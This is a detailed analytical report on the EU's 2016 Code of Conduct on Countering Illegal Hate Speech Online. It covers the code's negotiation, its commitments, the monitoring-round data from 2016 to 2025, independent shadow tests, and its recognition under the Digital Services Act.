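# The EU's 2016 hate speech code with online platforms, and what it suggests for voluntary AI codes

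## How the 2016 code was made and what the companies promised

The Code of Conduct on Countering Illegal Hate Speech Online is a voluntary agreement between the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, and social media companies. The Commission announced it on 31 May 2016 with Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and Google's YouTube. The four companies promised to review most reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours and to remove content where they judged it necessary. Eight more services joined over the next six years, and in January 2025 a revised version became part of the EU's framework for regulating online platforms. The EU has since adopted a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI models, and the older code's ten-year record can help in assessing it.

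Agreements of this kind are soft law, meaning written commitments that shape conduct but are not enforceable in court by themselves. Quintel and Ullrich (2018) observe in *Self Regulation of Fundamental Rights* that the Commission used mostly soft law in its early attempts to set rules for online platforms. The 2016 code nevertheless relies on two pieces of binding EU law and makes little sense without them.

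### The law behind the code

The code takes its definition of illegal hate speech from Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA, which EU governments adopted in 2008. The decision requires every member state to criminalise public, intentional incitement to violence or hatred against a group or one of its members on grounds of race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. The list does not include sexual orientation, gender or disability, though some national laws and the companies' own rules cover them.

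Member states have some discretion in how they define the crime in national law. Barbora Bukovská (2019), in *The European Commission’s Code of Conduct for Countering Illegal Hate Speech Online*, notes that a state may choose to punish only conduct that is likely to disturb public order or that is threatening, abusive or insulting. The same post can therefore be a crime in one country and lawful in another. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based association of digital rights groups, complained in *Commission responds to Ombudsman investigation on EU Internet Forum* of 28 different national definitions, one for each member state at the time.

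Under the E-Commerce Directive of 2000, a company that merely stores what its users write is not liable for illegal material it does not know about. Once it knows, it must quickly remove or block the material or lose this protection. Governments may not require platforms to monitor everything their users post, so a platform usually learns of an illegal post through a notice, which is a report asking it to review a specific item. After a notice arrives, leaving an illegal post online carries a legal risk, while deleting a lawful one carries almost none, so platforms had an incentive to delete reported posts even before the code was drafted.

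Article 16 of the same directive requires the Commission and the member states to encourage codes of conduct drawn up by trade, professional and consumer associations. The 2016 code cites Article 16 in a footnote but only loosely fits that description, since it came out of talks between the Commission and four individual companies.

### From the Brussels attacks to a signed text

The talks began in December 2015, when the Commission launched the EU Internet Forum, which brought internet companies, almost all of them American, together with member state officials to discuss terrorist content and hate speech. The four companies met the Commission behind closed doors from that month on, according to Eurasia Review's *Google, Microsoft, Twitter And Facebook Agree To Remove Hate Speech Online*. The talks took place amid rising hostility towards refugees and a fear that hate speech fed terrorism.

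On 22 March 2016, terrorists attacked Brussels. Two days later, the EU's justice and interior ministers held an extraordinary meeting and said in a joint statement that the Commission would step up its work with the companies and develop a code of conduct against online hate speech by June. The Commission and the companies published the code on 31 May.

Using documents that EDRi had obtained through a freedom of information request, Bukovská found that the Commission showed the code to the member states only a few days before publication. Civil society organisations had attended some of the Forum's discussions on hate speech, but the Commission kept them out of the negotiations on the code. On the day of the code's launch, EDRi (2016) and Access Now, another digital rights group, announced that they were leaving the Forum. They had never been admitted to the negotiations on the code, although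 some later accounts describe them as walking out of those talks. The European Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about EU institutions, was already examining how the Commission had handled a request for documents about the Forum's launch, a narrower matter than the exclusion itself.

Accounts differ on how freely the companies signed. Bukovská writes that the Commission developed the code under the threat of legislation. The US House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), a staff report issued under the committee's Republican majority, goes further and describes the code as an early step in a ten-year campaign of censorship. Its main evidence from 2016 is a warning by Věra Jourová, then the EU's justice commissioner, that the companies would have to "act quickly and make a strong effort" to show that an approach without legislation could work. Jourová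 said this in December, six months after the signing, so it is good evidence of pressure to carry out the code but only indirect evidence of pressure to sign it. The report also quotes internal emails in which Google staff said they had no real choice about joining, but those emails date from 2023 and concern the EU's separate code on disinformation. Even so, the companies almost certainly knew they were under pressure in the spring of 2016, because ministers had publicly set a deadline and the companies were negotiating with the Commission, which drafts EU legislation.

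The Commission has described the code as self-regulation. Michalon (2025), in *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech*, argues that it was co-regulation, in which a public authority shares rule-making with the companies it regulates. Michalon's reason is that the Commission promoted the code, negotiated its content and then designed the system for checking compliance. Those facts make co-regulation the more accurate term.

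### The commitments

The European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Countering Illegal Hate Speech Online* is three pages long and contains twelve commitments. The central ones require each company to have rules that prohibit incitement to violence and "hateful conduct", clear and effective processes for reviewing notices of illegal hate speech, and dedicated teams to review them. The companies also commit to reviewing "the majority of valid notifications" in less than 24 hours and removing the content or disabling access to it "if necessary".

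That last commitment is the only one with a number in it, and it is weaker than it looks. The deadline applies to reviewing notices, and the code sets no figure for removals. A company that receives 1,000 valid notices in a month meets the target if its staff review 501 of them within a day, even if they leave every post online because they judge that none has to go. The other 499 notices have no deadline at all. The company also judges whether a notice is too imprecise or badly substantiated to count as valid.

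Other commitments deal with the people who send notices. The companies are to seek partnerships with civil society organisations in more countries, and to support and train them to act as "trusted reporters". These are more commonly called trusted flaggers, which at this stage meant organisations that a platform had chosen to give a priority reporting channel. YouTube had started the practice by 2012. The companies and the member states are also to name national contact points, so that police forces and other authorities know how to report illegal hate speech and who to send it to. The remaining commitments, which are softer still, cover training staff, raising awareness among users, sharing good practice, and supporting "counter-narratives", meaning speech that answers hatred with argument. The Commission promised to promote the code to other platforms.

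The companies already did much of this. They had reporting buttons and rules against hate speech, and Meyer (2016) reported in *Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and Microsoft Sign Hate Speech Agreement* that Google said as much at the launch. The code added a public time target and an agreement to assess the commitments regularly, with a preliminary report due by the end of 2016. It did not specify who would do the measuring, and the Commission settled that only afterwards, when it recruited outside organisations to send test notices.

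### What happens to a notice

If a user in Austria reports a Facebook post that urges people to burn down a refugee hostel, Facebook first decides whether the report is precise and substantiated enough to be valid. A reviewer then compares the post with Facebook's own community guidelines, which prohibit incitement to violence, and removes it without considering Austrian law. Under the code, reviewers turn to national law only "where necessary", and the text does not define when that is. In practice, the question of national law arises when a post does not violate the company's guidelines.

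The order affects how widely a post is removed. YouTube, for example, removes content worldwide when it breaks the site's guidelines, but a company that finds a post illegal in only one country can block it just in that country.

EDRi's *Guide to the Code of Conduct on Hate Speech* (2016) predicted that the second check would never happen, because the companies' rules would come to ban everything that the law bans. That was slightly too strong. Facebook's own rules allowed Holocaust denial until 2020, though the company blocked it in some of the countries where it is a crime. But EDRi was probably right about plain incitement, which is the core of the definition. The guide also identified a problem for law enforcement. A company that deletes a post for breaking its own rules has not found that a crime took place and has no reason to pass anything to the police, so the user can post again.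 The national contact points do little about this, since they are mainly meant to carry notices from the authorities to the companies.

The code contains no sanctions. A company that missed the code's target or stopped trying faced no fine or complaints body, only bad publicity and possible legislation. The code also sets no target for removals, which is easier to defend because a quota would reward companies for deleting lawful posts. The lack of any provision for people whose posts are removed is harder to defend. The companies did not commit to giving them a reason or hearing an appeal, and Bukovská adds that the code has no safeguard against people who misuse the notice system. Her claim that users had no possibility of contesting a removal goes too far, since a company could choose to offer an appeal, but the code gave users no right to one.

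### The objection: censorship by proxy

Critics built a constitutional argument on these features. Under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, any restriction on free expression must have a basis in law, and a person silenced by a public authority can take that authority to court. A company that deletes a post under its terms of service, however, is applying a contract. If the authority persuades the company to widen its terms and apply them faster, the effect on the speaker may be the same, but there is no official decision to challenge. In the title of a 2017 article, the legal scholar Aleksandra Kuczerawy asked whether the code was an example of "state interference by proxy". EDRi and Access Now had already taken essentially that view in their joint statement, where they called the agreement a likely breach of the Charter and said that it reduced the law to "a second-class status" behind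 company rules.

In *The Role of U.S. Technology Companies as Enforcers*, Evelyn Aswad (2016) asked what the companies should have done, and concluded that the code was inconsistent with two sets of standards. The first is the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which set out companies' responsibilities to the people their business affects. The second is the standards of the Global Network Initiative, an alliance whose technology company members undertake to protect free expression and privacy when governments make demands of them.

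Bukovská, who works for the free expression organisation ARTICLE 19, criticised the legal definition itself. International law requires states to prohibit incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence, all of which can be seen in conduct. The Framework Decision adds incitement to hatred, which is a state of mind, and gives little guidance on how serious the speech must be. "Hateful conduct", the phrase the companies agreed to write into their rules, is even vaguer and could, in Bukovská's view, cover mere vulgar abuse. She also warned that police could use the new channels to press for the removal of posts when they had no power to order it.

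The Commission answered in a June 2017 Q&A, reproduced in EUbusiness' *Code of Conduct on countering illegal online hate speech 2nd monitoring* (2017). It said that the code "is not a legal document" and gives governments no right to take down content. Nobody can use it to make a company remove speech that is not illegal hate speech, and national courts still interpret the law. The words "I hate you" would not normally qualify as such speech. The Commission also argued that hate speech itself silences people. It cited a 2016 survey in which 75% of those who followed or joined online debates had come across abuse, threats or hate speech aimed at journalists, and nearly half of these said it put them off taking part. That is a fair point about free expression, although abuse is a much wider category than the crime the code addresses.

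The Commission was right on the narrow question of legal power, since no official could order a removal under the code and a company that refused broke no law. But the order of review weakens its reply. Reviewers start with company rules, which are broader than the criminal law, so the definition of illegal hate speech does not limit what they remove. After a notice sent under the code, a reviewer can delete a lawful but hateful post without ever considering whether it is illegal, which is the question the Commission's assurance depends on. The code did not require companies to remove lawful speech, but nothing in the procedure prevented them from doing so, and they did not have to record which removals involved lawful posts.

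EDRi objected that companies would not test posts against the law, while Bukovská objected that companies rather than courts would decide what is legal. Only having judges decide would satisfy both objections, and no court system could rule on so many notices within a day. The companies had also been deleting lawful posts under their own rules for years before the Commission took an interest. The code added official encouragement, but neither side has been able to show how many lawful posts companies removed because of it.

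### Who joined

The Commission kept its promise to recruit more platforms. *The EU Code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online*, published by the Commission, lists Instagram, Snapchat and Dailymotion as joining in 2018, the French gaming site Jeuxvideo.com in January 2019, TikTok in 2020 and LinkedIn in 2021. The messaging service Rakuten Viber joined in May 2022 and the streaming platform Twitch in June, bringing the total to twelve. Founding signatories already owned two of the new members: Facebook owned Instagram, and Microsoft owned LinkedIn. The messaging platform Telegram never signed, and a voluntary code does not bind platforms that choose to stay out. Bukovská had warned that strict moderation would push people who spread hatred towards platforms with looser rules.

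## Seven monitoring rounds, 2016 to 2022, and what their figures measure

The companies had agreed to regular assessment, and on 5 October 2016 a European Commission working group decided how to do it. Outside organisations then tested the companies in seven monitoring rounds, the last ending in May 2022. The results are the main evidence for the claim that the code worked. When the Commission published the fourth set in February 2019, it wrote in a heading that "self-regulation works".

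### How a round worked

Each round lasted six or seven weeks. In each country, one or more organisations collected posts they considered illegal under the national law implementing the Framework Decision. Most of the organisations were anti-racism, Jewish, Roma or LGBT groups, and a few were public bodies. They usually reported a post first through the tools open to any user, without identifying themselves, and noted whether and when the platform removed it or replied. If nothing happened, organisations the platform had accepted as trusted flaggers often reported the post again through their priority channel to see whether the outcome changed. The Commission compiled the records and published the averages in a factsheet.

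The first round involved 12 organisations in nine countries, and the seventh involved 36 in 21. The Commission's factsheets give these results:

| Round | Tests carried out | Results published | Notices | Reviewed within 24 hours | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oct–Nov 2016 | Dec 2016 | 600 | 40% | 28.2% |
| 2 | Mar–May 2017 | June 2017 | 2,575 | 51.4% | 59.1% |
| 3 | Nov–Dec 2017 | Jan 2018 | 2,982 | 81.7% | 70% |
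| 4 | Nov–Dec 2018 | Feb 2019 | 4,392 | 88.9% | 71.7% |
| 5 | Nov–Dec 2019 | June 2020 | 4,364 | 90.4% | 71% |
| 6 | Mar–Apr 2021 | Oct 2021 | 4,543 | 81% | 62.5% |
| 7 | Mar–May 2022 | Nov 2022 | 3,634 | 64.4% | 63.6% |

The removal rate is fairly easy to interpret, because anyone can check whether a post is still online. The 24-hour review rate is harder to interpret, because nobody outside a company can see when a moderator reads a notice. In its own tests, described in its *Monitoring Report*, the International Network Against Cyber Hate (INACH) therefore recorded when a platform acted or replied. This measure cannot distinguish a platform that reviews a post, keeps it online and sends no reply from one that ignores the notice.

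The Commission's figures on review times have no category for notices that drew no visible response, though there were many. From the second round onwards, the shares of notices assessed within a day, within two days, within a week and later add up to 100%. The European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2021) reports that in the sixth round YouTube removed 58.8% of the posts reported to it and replied to 7.3% of notices, so at most about 66% of notices led to a removal or a reply. Yet in the same factsheet, YouTube is listed as having assessed 88.8% of notices within 24 hours. The Commission does not explain the discrepancy. It may have calculated the review rate only from notices that drew a response. If so, a company could improve its score by ignoring difficult notices.

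### 2022: a sharp fall, with every company on target

The seventh round shows most clearly how little the code's target required. The average share of notices reviewed within 24 hours had fallen by 26 percentage points since the fifth round. The European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022) gives rates of 91.7% for TikTok, 83.3% for YouTube, 63.8% for Facebook (down from 95.7% in the fifth round), 56.9% for Instagram and 54.3% for Twitter. The Commission still reported that all the companies were on target, because the code's target was to review only "the majority" of notices within 24 hours.

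The target was informative at first. EUbusiness' *Social media giants making progress on hate speech, EU reports* (2017) noted that only Facebook met it in the second round. By the third round, all three companies tested were above 50%, and after that, meeting the target did not show whether a company was improving or getting worse.

In the European Commission's press release on the results, *EU Code of Conduct against online hate speech* (2022), Věra Jourová called the trend "worrying" and Justice Commissioner Didier Reynders told the companies to step up their commitment. Neither explained the fall. The tests ended five months before Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter in October 2022, so his takeover was not the reason.

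Removal rates varied much more between companies. YouTube removed 90.4% of reported posts, Facebook 69.1%, TikTok 60.2%, Instagram 58.4% and Twitter 45.4%. The code sets no target for removal rates, though the European Commission sometimes wrote as if there were one. Its *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2020) described Twitter, which had removed 35.9%, as "not in target".

Removal rates also depended on who sent the notice. In 2022 the rate was roughly 83% for trusted flaggers' notices and 58% for ordinary users', a gap of 25.4 percentage points, compared with only 4.8 points in the fourth round. The gap probably understates the advantage of the trusted flaggers' priority channel, because they often used it for posts that a platform had already declined to remove, which should be harder cases. Most people who report hate speech have no such channel, so the ordinary-user rate is a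 better guide to what they can expect.

### How the mix of platforms moves the average

The overall removal rate depends on how many notices the organisations send to each company, as well as on the share each company removes. In 2022 Facebook received 1,558 notices, Twitter 1,097, YouTube 423, Instagram 398, TikTok 151 and Jeuxvideo.com seven. Weighting each company's removal rate by its number of notices gives an average of about 63%, close to the published figure.

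In 2016, Facebook received 270 notices, Twitter 163 and YouTube 123. Applying the 2022 removal rates to that mix gives:

(270 × 69.1% + 163 × 45.4% + 123 × 90.4%) ÷ 556 ≈ 67%

The average is four points higher, although no company behaved differently. YouTube, which had the highest removal rate in 2022, accounts for 22% of the notices in this calculation but received 12% of that year's notices.

A four-point shift is small compared with the rise in the average removal rate from 28% to 70% between 2016 and 2018, but after the third round the average moved by more than that only once, when it fell from 71% to 62.5% in 2021. It rose by about one point between 2021 and 2022 because YouTube's rate jumped from 58.8% to 90.4%, while the rates for Facebook, Twitter, Instagram and TikTok all fell.

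### What the sample leaves out

The Commission acknowledged in its factsheets that the figures are not statistically representative. Each organisation chose which posts to report based on its field of work and staff time. In the fifth round, one Lithuanian LGBT group sent 1,002 of the 4,364 notices, and the share of notices about sexual orientation doubled to 33%. Country figures often depend on about a hundred posts from one organisation. In Hungary, where the Háttér Society sent all the notices in both years, the removal rate was 94.5% in 2017 and 36.1% in 2021.

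Some signatories were never tested. Microsoft received no notices in any of the seven rounds, and Snapchat received none after it joined. The rounds also did not measure how much hate speech the platforms carried, or how much of it nobody reported.

The most serious omission is that the monitoring did not test whether platforms wrongly removed lawful posts. The organisations reported only posts they believed to be illegal, so they could detect only failures to remove illegal content. To detect wrongful removals, they would also have had to report offensive but lawful posts and count how many were taken down. Nobody did this in any of the seven rounds, so the results could not settle the free expression objection to the code.

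The Commission nevertheless found the figures reassuring. In the fourth round, companies removed 85.5% of posts calling for murder or violence but only 58.5% of those using defamatory words or pictures about a group. It inferred that reviewers were working "scrupulously and with full regard to protected speech". EUbusiness reported a similar argument in 2020, that the steady average removal rate showed platforms were avoiding the removal of lawful content. The difference between the two kinds of post does suggest that reviewers were not deleting everything on request, but it does not show how many of the deleted posts were lawful.

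It is also unclear whether all the reported posts were illegal. A Commission official told The Brussels Times in January 2018 (*Fight against illegal hate speech shows improvement*) that some notices might concern "grey area content". In the same article, Jourová said she did not expect a removal rate of 100%: "In case of doubt the content should remain." In 2022 Facebook disputed 15.5% of the cases sent to it, saying the posts broke neither its own rules nor local law. It had left 30.9% online, so even by its own account, about half of the posts it left online should probably have been removed.

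### Did companies behave better when they knew about the tests?

The Commission told the companies roughly when to expect a monitoring round, but not the exact dates. Organisations that took part told Michalon that platforms could also recognise a round from the unusual pattern of reports. One interviewee said that in the companies' European offices "no one takes sick leave or goes on holidays" during the rounds.

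Michalon also asked the participating organisations to rate how accurately the Commission's reports represented the way platforms normally dealt with hate speech. The average score was 2.70 out of 5 in 2019, from 27 organisations, and 2.74 in 2022, from 23. These organisations had an interest in stricter moderation, but they had also gathered the data and knew the method well. They kept taking part largely because the rounds gave them better contacts with the platforms and with one another.

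A Commission official whom Michalon interviewed conceded that the companies probably knew when a round was under way, but denied that this affected how they handled hate speech. The official defended the advance notice as a matter of transparency.

Several groups used EU money to test the official's claim through shadow monitoring, meaning tests outside the official rounds. INACH and sCAN, a project of organisations in nine countries, ran the first in May and June 2019. The Latvian Centre for Human Rights' *Results of the Monitoring Exercise of online hate speech* describes it as the first test that the platforms did not know about. INACH found that the companies removed or restricted 70.6% of the reported posts, barely less than in the official round six months earlier. YouTube's rate, however, fell from 85.4% to 67.8%.

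The second sCAN test supports the critics more strongly. It began in January 2020, about five weeks after the fifth official round ended, and the companies removed 58% of 484 reported posts, against 71% in the official round. The mix of platforms was similar, but the countries and topics were not, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to the lack of warning. The review rates differ even more, at 44% for ordinary users' notices against an official 90.4%, but much of that gap may come from a different counting method. INACH counted every notice, including the 47% that showed no sign of assessment after a week. Without those, its figure would be 83%.

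OpCode, a project covering Estonia, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Spain, ran its first test in the same weeks. The Estonian Human Rights Centre's *How effectively do social media platforms remove hate speech?* (2020) reported low removal rates and large differences between the five countries. An EU-wide average conceals differences like the one in an OpCode result Michalon cites, in which platforms assessed 98% of notices from Estonia and Slovakia but 2% of those from Romania.

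The best comparison dates from 2021, because it used the same countries and began five days after the official round ended. *First Shadow Monitoring Report 2021* (Feijoo and Berecz, 2021) found a removal rate of 60.5%, against 62.8% in the official round. The 24-hour review rate was almost 13 points lower, and platforms replied to far fewer notices. *Final Shadow Monitoring Report 2022* (Schoorl and Feijoo, 2022) describes a smaller test in 2022, which again found removal rates close to the official ones on four of the five platforms. On YouTube the rate was 37%, against 92% in the official round in the same countries, although few of the 269 notices went to YouTube.

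There is therefore fairly good evidence that companies responded faster and replied more often during official rounds. Removal rates usually differed little, except at YouTube, which removed less in all four years of unannounced tests. By June 2020 the Commission had partly moved away from its official's position. EU Neighbours South, an EU-funded news site, reported that the Commission was asking platforms for more consistency because comparable tests at other times had shown "divergences in performance".

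There were no official rounds in 2023 or 2024, while the Commission and the companies negotiated a revised code. During this period, INACH and 21 partner organisations ran SafeNet, a project that sent notices continuously for two years. According to INACH's totals, platforms assessed about 32% of 19,486 notices within 24 hours and removed about 30% of the posts. INACH's *D-2.5 SafeNet Final Report* states that about 6% of the reports concerned harmful rather than illegal speech, which is too few to explain such low rates. But without official rounds in the same years for comparison, it is unclear whether companies did worse only between official rounds or had become worse all year round.

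A six-week shadow test in September and October 2024 had similar results. Berecz and Hofacker (2024), in *Monitoring Report 2024*, found that no platform removed half of the posts that testers reported as ordinary users. TikTok had the highest removal rate, at 49.7%, while YouTube removed 10.2%. Facebook removed 71.7% of the posts reported by trusted flaggers, compared with 37.4% of those reported by ordinary users, but YouTube removed only 15.7% of the posts trusted flaggers reported.

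### What caused the early rise?

Most of the rise in removal rates took place between the first round and the third. Facebook's rate went from 28.3% to 79.8%, YouTube's from 48.5% to 75% and Twitter's from 19.1% to 45.7%. Because all three rates rose so much, a change in the mix of platforms does not explain the overall increase.

The addition of new countries and organisations does not explain the rise either. Italy's anti-discrimination office, UNAR, sent all the Italian notices in both of the first two rounds, and the removal rate for them rose from 3.6% to 81.7% in about six months. The rate for notices from the Austrian group ZARA rose from 11.4% to 76.1%. Some of the increase may reflect better notices, which the European Commission credited to cooperation with the companies. But changes this large almost certainly mean the companies were treating reports differently. The Commission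 noted in January 2018 that they had hired more reviewers.

It is much less certain that the code was the reason, because Germany was putting pressure on the same companies at the same time. The German justice ministry had set up a task force with Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, in which the companies promised to remove hate speech that was illegal under German law. The government paid jugendschutz.net, a youth protection organisation, to check whether they did. Jugendschutz.net ran three tests, in April and May 2016, July and August 2016, and January and February 2017. Its testers first reported posts as ordinary users and then, where necessary, under the organisation's name. According to Michalon, the Commission drew on this experience when it designed the EU rounds.

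In the last German test, YouTube removed 90% of the illegal posts that testers reported as ordinary users, Facebook 39% and Twitter 1%. Heiko Maas, the justice minister, concluded that the voluntary approach had not worked and presented a bill in March 2017. Parliament passed it in June as the Network Enforcement Act. From January 2018, platforms with more than two million registered users in Germany had to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint and most other unlawful posts within seven days. Companies that systematically failed to comply faced fines of up to €50 million.

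These dates overlap almost exactly with the rise in the EU figures. The second round began six days after Maas presented the bill, and the third ended about two weeks before the new duties applied. The removal rate for German notices rose from 52% in the first round to 80% in the second and 100% in the third, though the third figure covers only 45 posts.

Removals also rose steeply in Italy and Austria, which had no law like Germany's. The German law may still have contributed to those increases, because the companies applied largely the same rules across Europe and reviewers hired because of the law could also handle notices from other countries, particularly Austria, where most posts are in German. Separating the law's effect from the code's would require a platform subject to only one of them, but Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, the only companies tested in the first three rounds, had all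 signed the code and were large enough to fall under the law.

Jourová nevertheless credited the code when she presented the third round's results in January 2018, less than three weeks after the German duties took effect. She told The Brussels Times that the code worked as a voluntary tool and that further EU legislation was unlikely.

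## How the code became part of the Digital Services Act, 2023 to 2026

In October 2022 the EU adopted the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and places its strictest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The DSA turned several of the voluntary promises of 2016 into law. Platforms must now let anyone report illegal content and must decide on each notice promptly, carefully and objectively. They must give priority to notices from trusted flaggers, which under the DSA are organisations that a national regulator has approved. When a platform removes a post, the user has a right to a reason and an appeal, which the 2016 code did not provide.

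The European Commission's *Commission Opinion of 20.1.2025 on the assessment of the Code of conduct* (2025) acknowledges that the code inspired some of these duties. Once the duties were law, the code was needed less, and the Commission and the companies began rewriting it.

### Two years without official tests

The talks began in March 2023. The companies submitted a new text on 29 April 2024 and asked the Commission in June to assess it under the DSA.

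The Commission cancelled the eighth monitoring round without announcing it publicly, after INACH had already invited organisations to apply. A Commission official told Michalon this was because the code was being revised. Someone at a civil society organisation said the Commission did not want to put "extra pressure" on the companies during a negotiation. Both explanations may be true, but the second is uncomfortable because the revised code also had to settle how future tests would work. The Commission gave INACH the money for the official round to run a shadow test instead, and did the same in 2024.

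Civil society organisations had by then run the tests for six years. They repeatedly asked to join the negotiations, but the Commission neither admitted them nor told them how the talks were going. According to the organisations, the Commission pointed out that they had not taken part in 2016 either. Michalon argues that this ran counter to Article 45 of the DSA, which names civil society among those who can help draw up codes. That is slightly too strong, since under the article the Commission "may" invite them but does not have to. Still, a Commission official had said that civil society's role in the hate speech code inspired this provision.

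### What recognition changed in law

On 20 January 2025 the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, recognised the revised code under Article 45. That article requires them to encourage voluntary codes and to check that each has specific objectives, ways of measuring progress and due regard for everyone affected. Recognition does not make the commitments legally binding. If signatories systematically break them, Article 45 only lets the Commission and the Board "invite" the companies to take action.

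The stronger effect comes from Articles 34 and 35, which apply only to the largest services. These services must carry out a yearly assessment of the risks they create, including the spread of illegal content, and take effective measures against those risks. Article 35(1)(h) lists participation in a code as one such measure. A company that keeps its commitments can therefore cite them when the Commission asks what it is doing about hate speech. But the Commission's Opinion states that joining a code creates no presumption of compliance. The Commission can still fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover if it finds the company's measures inadequate.

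Article 37 also requires the largest services to pay for an independent audit every year of whether they comply with the DSA and with any recognised code they have joined. Seven of the twelve signatories are large enough to be audited: Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Snapchat, TikTok, X (formerly Twitter) and YouTube. Dailymotion, Jeuxvideo.com, Microsoft's consumer services, Rakuten Viber and Twitch have made the same commitments but do not have to be audited.

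Recital 103 of the DSA, one of the explanatory passages that precede its articles, affirms that companies are free to decide whether to join a code of conduct. Under recital 104, however, if a company refuses an invitation to join "without proper explanations", the Commission may take that into account when judging whether the company has broken the DSA. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but cannot create a duty by themselves, so a refusal is not an offence, though it could count against a company already under investigation.

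The first audit under the code covered little of it. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) describes the accounting firm EY's audit of YouTube for 20 January to 31 May 2025. EY gave YouTube a negative mark on the commitment to handle notices promptly, because YouTube had been late with two notices from trusted flaggers. But the 24-hour target, the only commitment with a number in it, was listed as not subject to audit, as were the commitments on monitoring. The most likely reason is that no monitoring round had taken place yet.

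### New rules for the tests

The revised code commits each company to review at least 50% of monitoring reporters' notices within 24 hours, and to use its best efforts to reach 67%. Monitoring reporters are non-profit or public bodies with expertise in hate speech, approved to send test notices for at most six weeks a year.

The new target adds a higher aim but covers fewer notices than the old one. In 2016 the companies promised to review most valid notices within a day, whoever sent them and whenever they arrived. The revised figure applies only to notices from the approved testers. For notices from anyone else, the DSA requires a timely decision but sets no deadline in hours.

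Mor and Shany's *Something Old, Something New* argues that the target should be close to 100% for the largest platforms, which had reached about 90% under the old code and can afford the staff. The paper sometimes wrongly implies that the target also covers removals. Its argument still holds for reviews, because the test notices are only a tiny part of what these companies handle.

The companies also have the final say on who tests them, though they cannot exclude trusted flaggers appointed under the DSA. The selection procedure is confidential. The Commission calls the exercise "mystery shopping", but the companies approve the testers, who under the code must use special reporting channels where these exist. Mor and Shany ask how anyone will ensure that notices sent this way do not get better treatment than those from ordinary users. The code does not address this, and the same doubt applied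 to the earlier rounds.

A company can also now class a notice as an error, for example because the reporter used the wrong channel, or dispute that the post is illegal. This affects how the results are calculated, because they list both kinds of case separately. A reporter with too many such cases can face suspension.

Suppose reporters send a platform 100 notices. The platform removes 40 posts, leaves 20 online, classes 20 notices as errors and disputes the remaining 20. Its removal rate is 40% of all notices, 50% excluding errors, and 67% excluding both errors and disputed cases. Excluding errors is defensible, although a post also stays online when an ordinary user picks the wrong form. Excluding disputed cases is harder to justify, because the test is largely meant to measure whether platforms recognise illegal hate speech.

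The review procedure has changed less. Companies now check a post against their own policies "and/or" the applicable law, whereas the 2016 code had them check national law only if necessary. Mor and Shany object that this still lets private rules replace legislation. The wording matters more than it did in 2016, when critics assumed that company rules would always be stricter than the criminal law. In January 2025, the month the Commission recognised the code, Meta announced looser rules on hate speech in the United States. If a company's rules come to prohibit less than national law does, only the legal check will catch the illegal posts that those rules allow.

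### The 2025 round

The first tests under the revised code ran from 3 November to 12 December 2025, and the Commission published the results on 10 April 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026) reports that 41 monitoring reporters from 24 countries sent 3,356 notices, and that the platforms reviewed 57.7% of them within 24 hours and removed 60.6% of the posts. The review rate was above the target of 50% but below the 67% the platforms were to aim for.

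All twelve signatories agreed to take part, but only Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube received relevant notices. According to the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026), all of these except X considered a significant share of the cases to be errors or disputed. Many of the errors arose because reporters used the wrong channel.

TikTok's results show how much a removal rate can depend on which notices are counted. TikTok received 362 notices, of which 241 counted as valid. Its removal rate was 83.8% for notices sent through designated channels and 67.7% for those sent through ordinary ones. If those rates cover only valid notices, as seems likely, TikTok removed between 163 and 202 posts, which would be 45% to 56% of all 362 notices, assuming it removed none of the posts in the other 121.

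INACH, which coordinated the round, published a separate count of more than 2,000 cases from about 20 of the participating organisations. In the table, "partner channel" means a priority channel that the platform grants, not trusted flagger status under the DSA.

| Platform | Removed, ordinary reports | Removed, partner channel | Assessed within 24 hours | No sign of assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
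| TikTok | 61.6% | 66.7% | 76.9% | 18.5% |
| Facebook | 60.4% | 35.5% | 72.3% | 4.9% |
| X | about 53% | 52.6% | 55.0% | 40.8% |
| Instagram | 39.2% | 17.4% | 82.2% | 0% |
| YouTube | 26.9% | no data | 19.9% | 74.1% |

YouTube's 24-hour rate of 19.9% is hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement that the platforms kept their commitment to review most notices within a day. Much of the gap probably arises because INACH, as in its earlier tests, counted only visible responses. YouTube left about three-quarters of notices unanswered, but it answered about 77% of the rest within a day. The figure is therefore good evidence that YouTube rarely replies, but only weak evidence that its reviewers are slow. Instagram's figure has the opposite problem. INACH lists no Instagram notice as unassessed, yet 13.4% got no feedback, and counting those would lower its 24-hour rate to about 71%.

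YouTube's removal rate of 26.9% is more troubling, because removal rates do not depend on replies. Its published rate in the last official round, in 2022, was 90.4%. YouTube may have disputed many of the new cases, and INACH's members reported that it often emailed them to ask for more evidence. But shadow tests had found similarly low rates at YouTube for years.

The results for Meta's partner channels are also surprising, because trusted flaggers had done better than ordinary users in earlier rounds. INACH gives no explanation, though its members may again have used these channels only for posts that Meta had already declined to remove.

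Language remained an obstacle. No platform removed any of the reported posts in Maltese, even when the reporters supplied translations. The organisations also complained that X and YouTube sometimes blocked a post in one country and left it visible elsewhere. That makes compliance harder to check, but under a definition based on national law, a post that is illegal only in Spain needs to be blocked only there.

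Electron Libre, a French news site, compared the new removal rate with the roughly 64% of 2022 and reported a slight decline. The Commission rightly says that nobody should make such comparisons, because the method has changed significantly. Reporters now use designated channels where these exist, instead of starting as ordinary users. The separate treatment of errors and disputed cases can also move a rate by many points even if a platform does nothing differently. As a result, the EU's only long series of official figures on the subject ended in 2022.

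### Checks from outside the code

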